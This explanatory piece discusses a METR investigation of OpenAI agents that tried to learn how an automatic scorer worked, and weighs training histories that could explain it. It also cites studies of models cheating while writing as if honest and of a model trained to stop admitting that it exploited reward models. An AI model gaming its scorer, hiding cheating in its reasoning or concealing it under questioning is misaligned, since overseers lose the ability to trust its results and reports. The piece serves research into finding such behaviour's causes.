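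METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they had concluded from the paper describing the test that the scorer would also check how they obtained those answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included that check.

The agents' beliefs about the reward therefore came at least partly from text, and were probably wrong. Rewards from this scorer could not have taught them to worry about a check it did not make, although rewards from graders earlier in their training might have. If so, both past reward and reading contributed to these beliefs.

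It is also unclear what the agents ultimately wanted. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to get information for the group. An agent interested only in its own score would have little reason to do this unless it expected to benefit from the results. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives, such as wanting to be deployed, that could develop for the same reasons as an interest in reward.

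At least three training histories could lead to the behavior that METR observed:

- OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for investigating a scorer, perhaps by accident. Understanding the scorer was then not a never-rewarded goal.
- It had rewarded other kinds of cheating, and the agents generalised from these.
- It had rewarded only persistence on honest tasks, and the agents combined this persistence with what they had read about the scorer.

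If all three histories make the observed behavior equally likely, observing it cannot show which is correct. Someone who thought the first history three times as likely as the second before the incident should still think so afterwards. The histories probably don't predict exactly the same behavior, but outsiders would need to know much more about the training to work out how their predictions differ.

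METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Reasoning can show what an agent is trying to do without showing which rewards or texts led it to that aim. It can also mislead. When Golechha and colleagues penalised models for departing too far from their original behavior, some cheated while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly. Questioning a model may not help either, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs to stop admitting that it was exploiting reward models.

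METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training.

Qi and colleagues simulated a similar situation. Their model attacked after training that rewarded cheating, but the version from before that training did not. They tentatively conclude that rewarded cheating is a plausible contributor to recent incidents. They used an Anthropic model, so the experiment shows that such training can lead to this behavior but does not establish that OpenAI's training did.

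The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehavior can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning. Investigators with access to earlier versions of the agents could repeat the test to find when the behavior first appeared. They could then search the training records from before that point for any reward for investigating a scorer.
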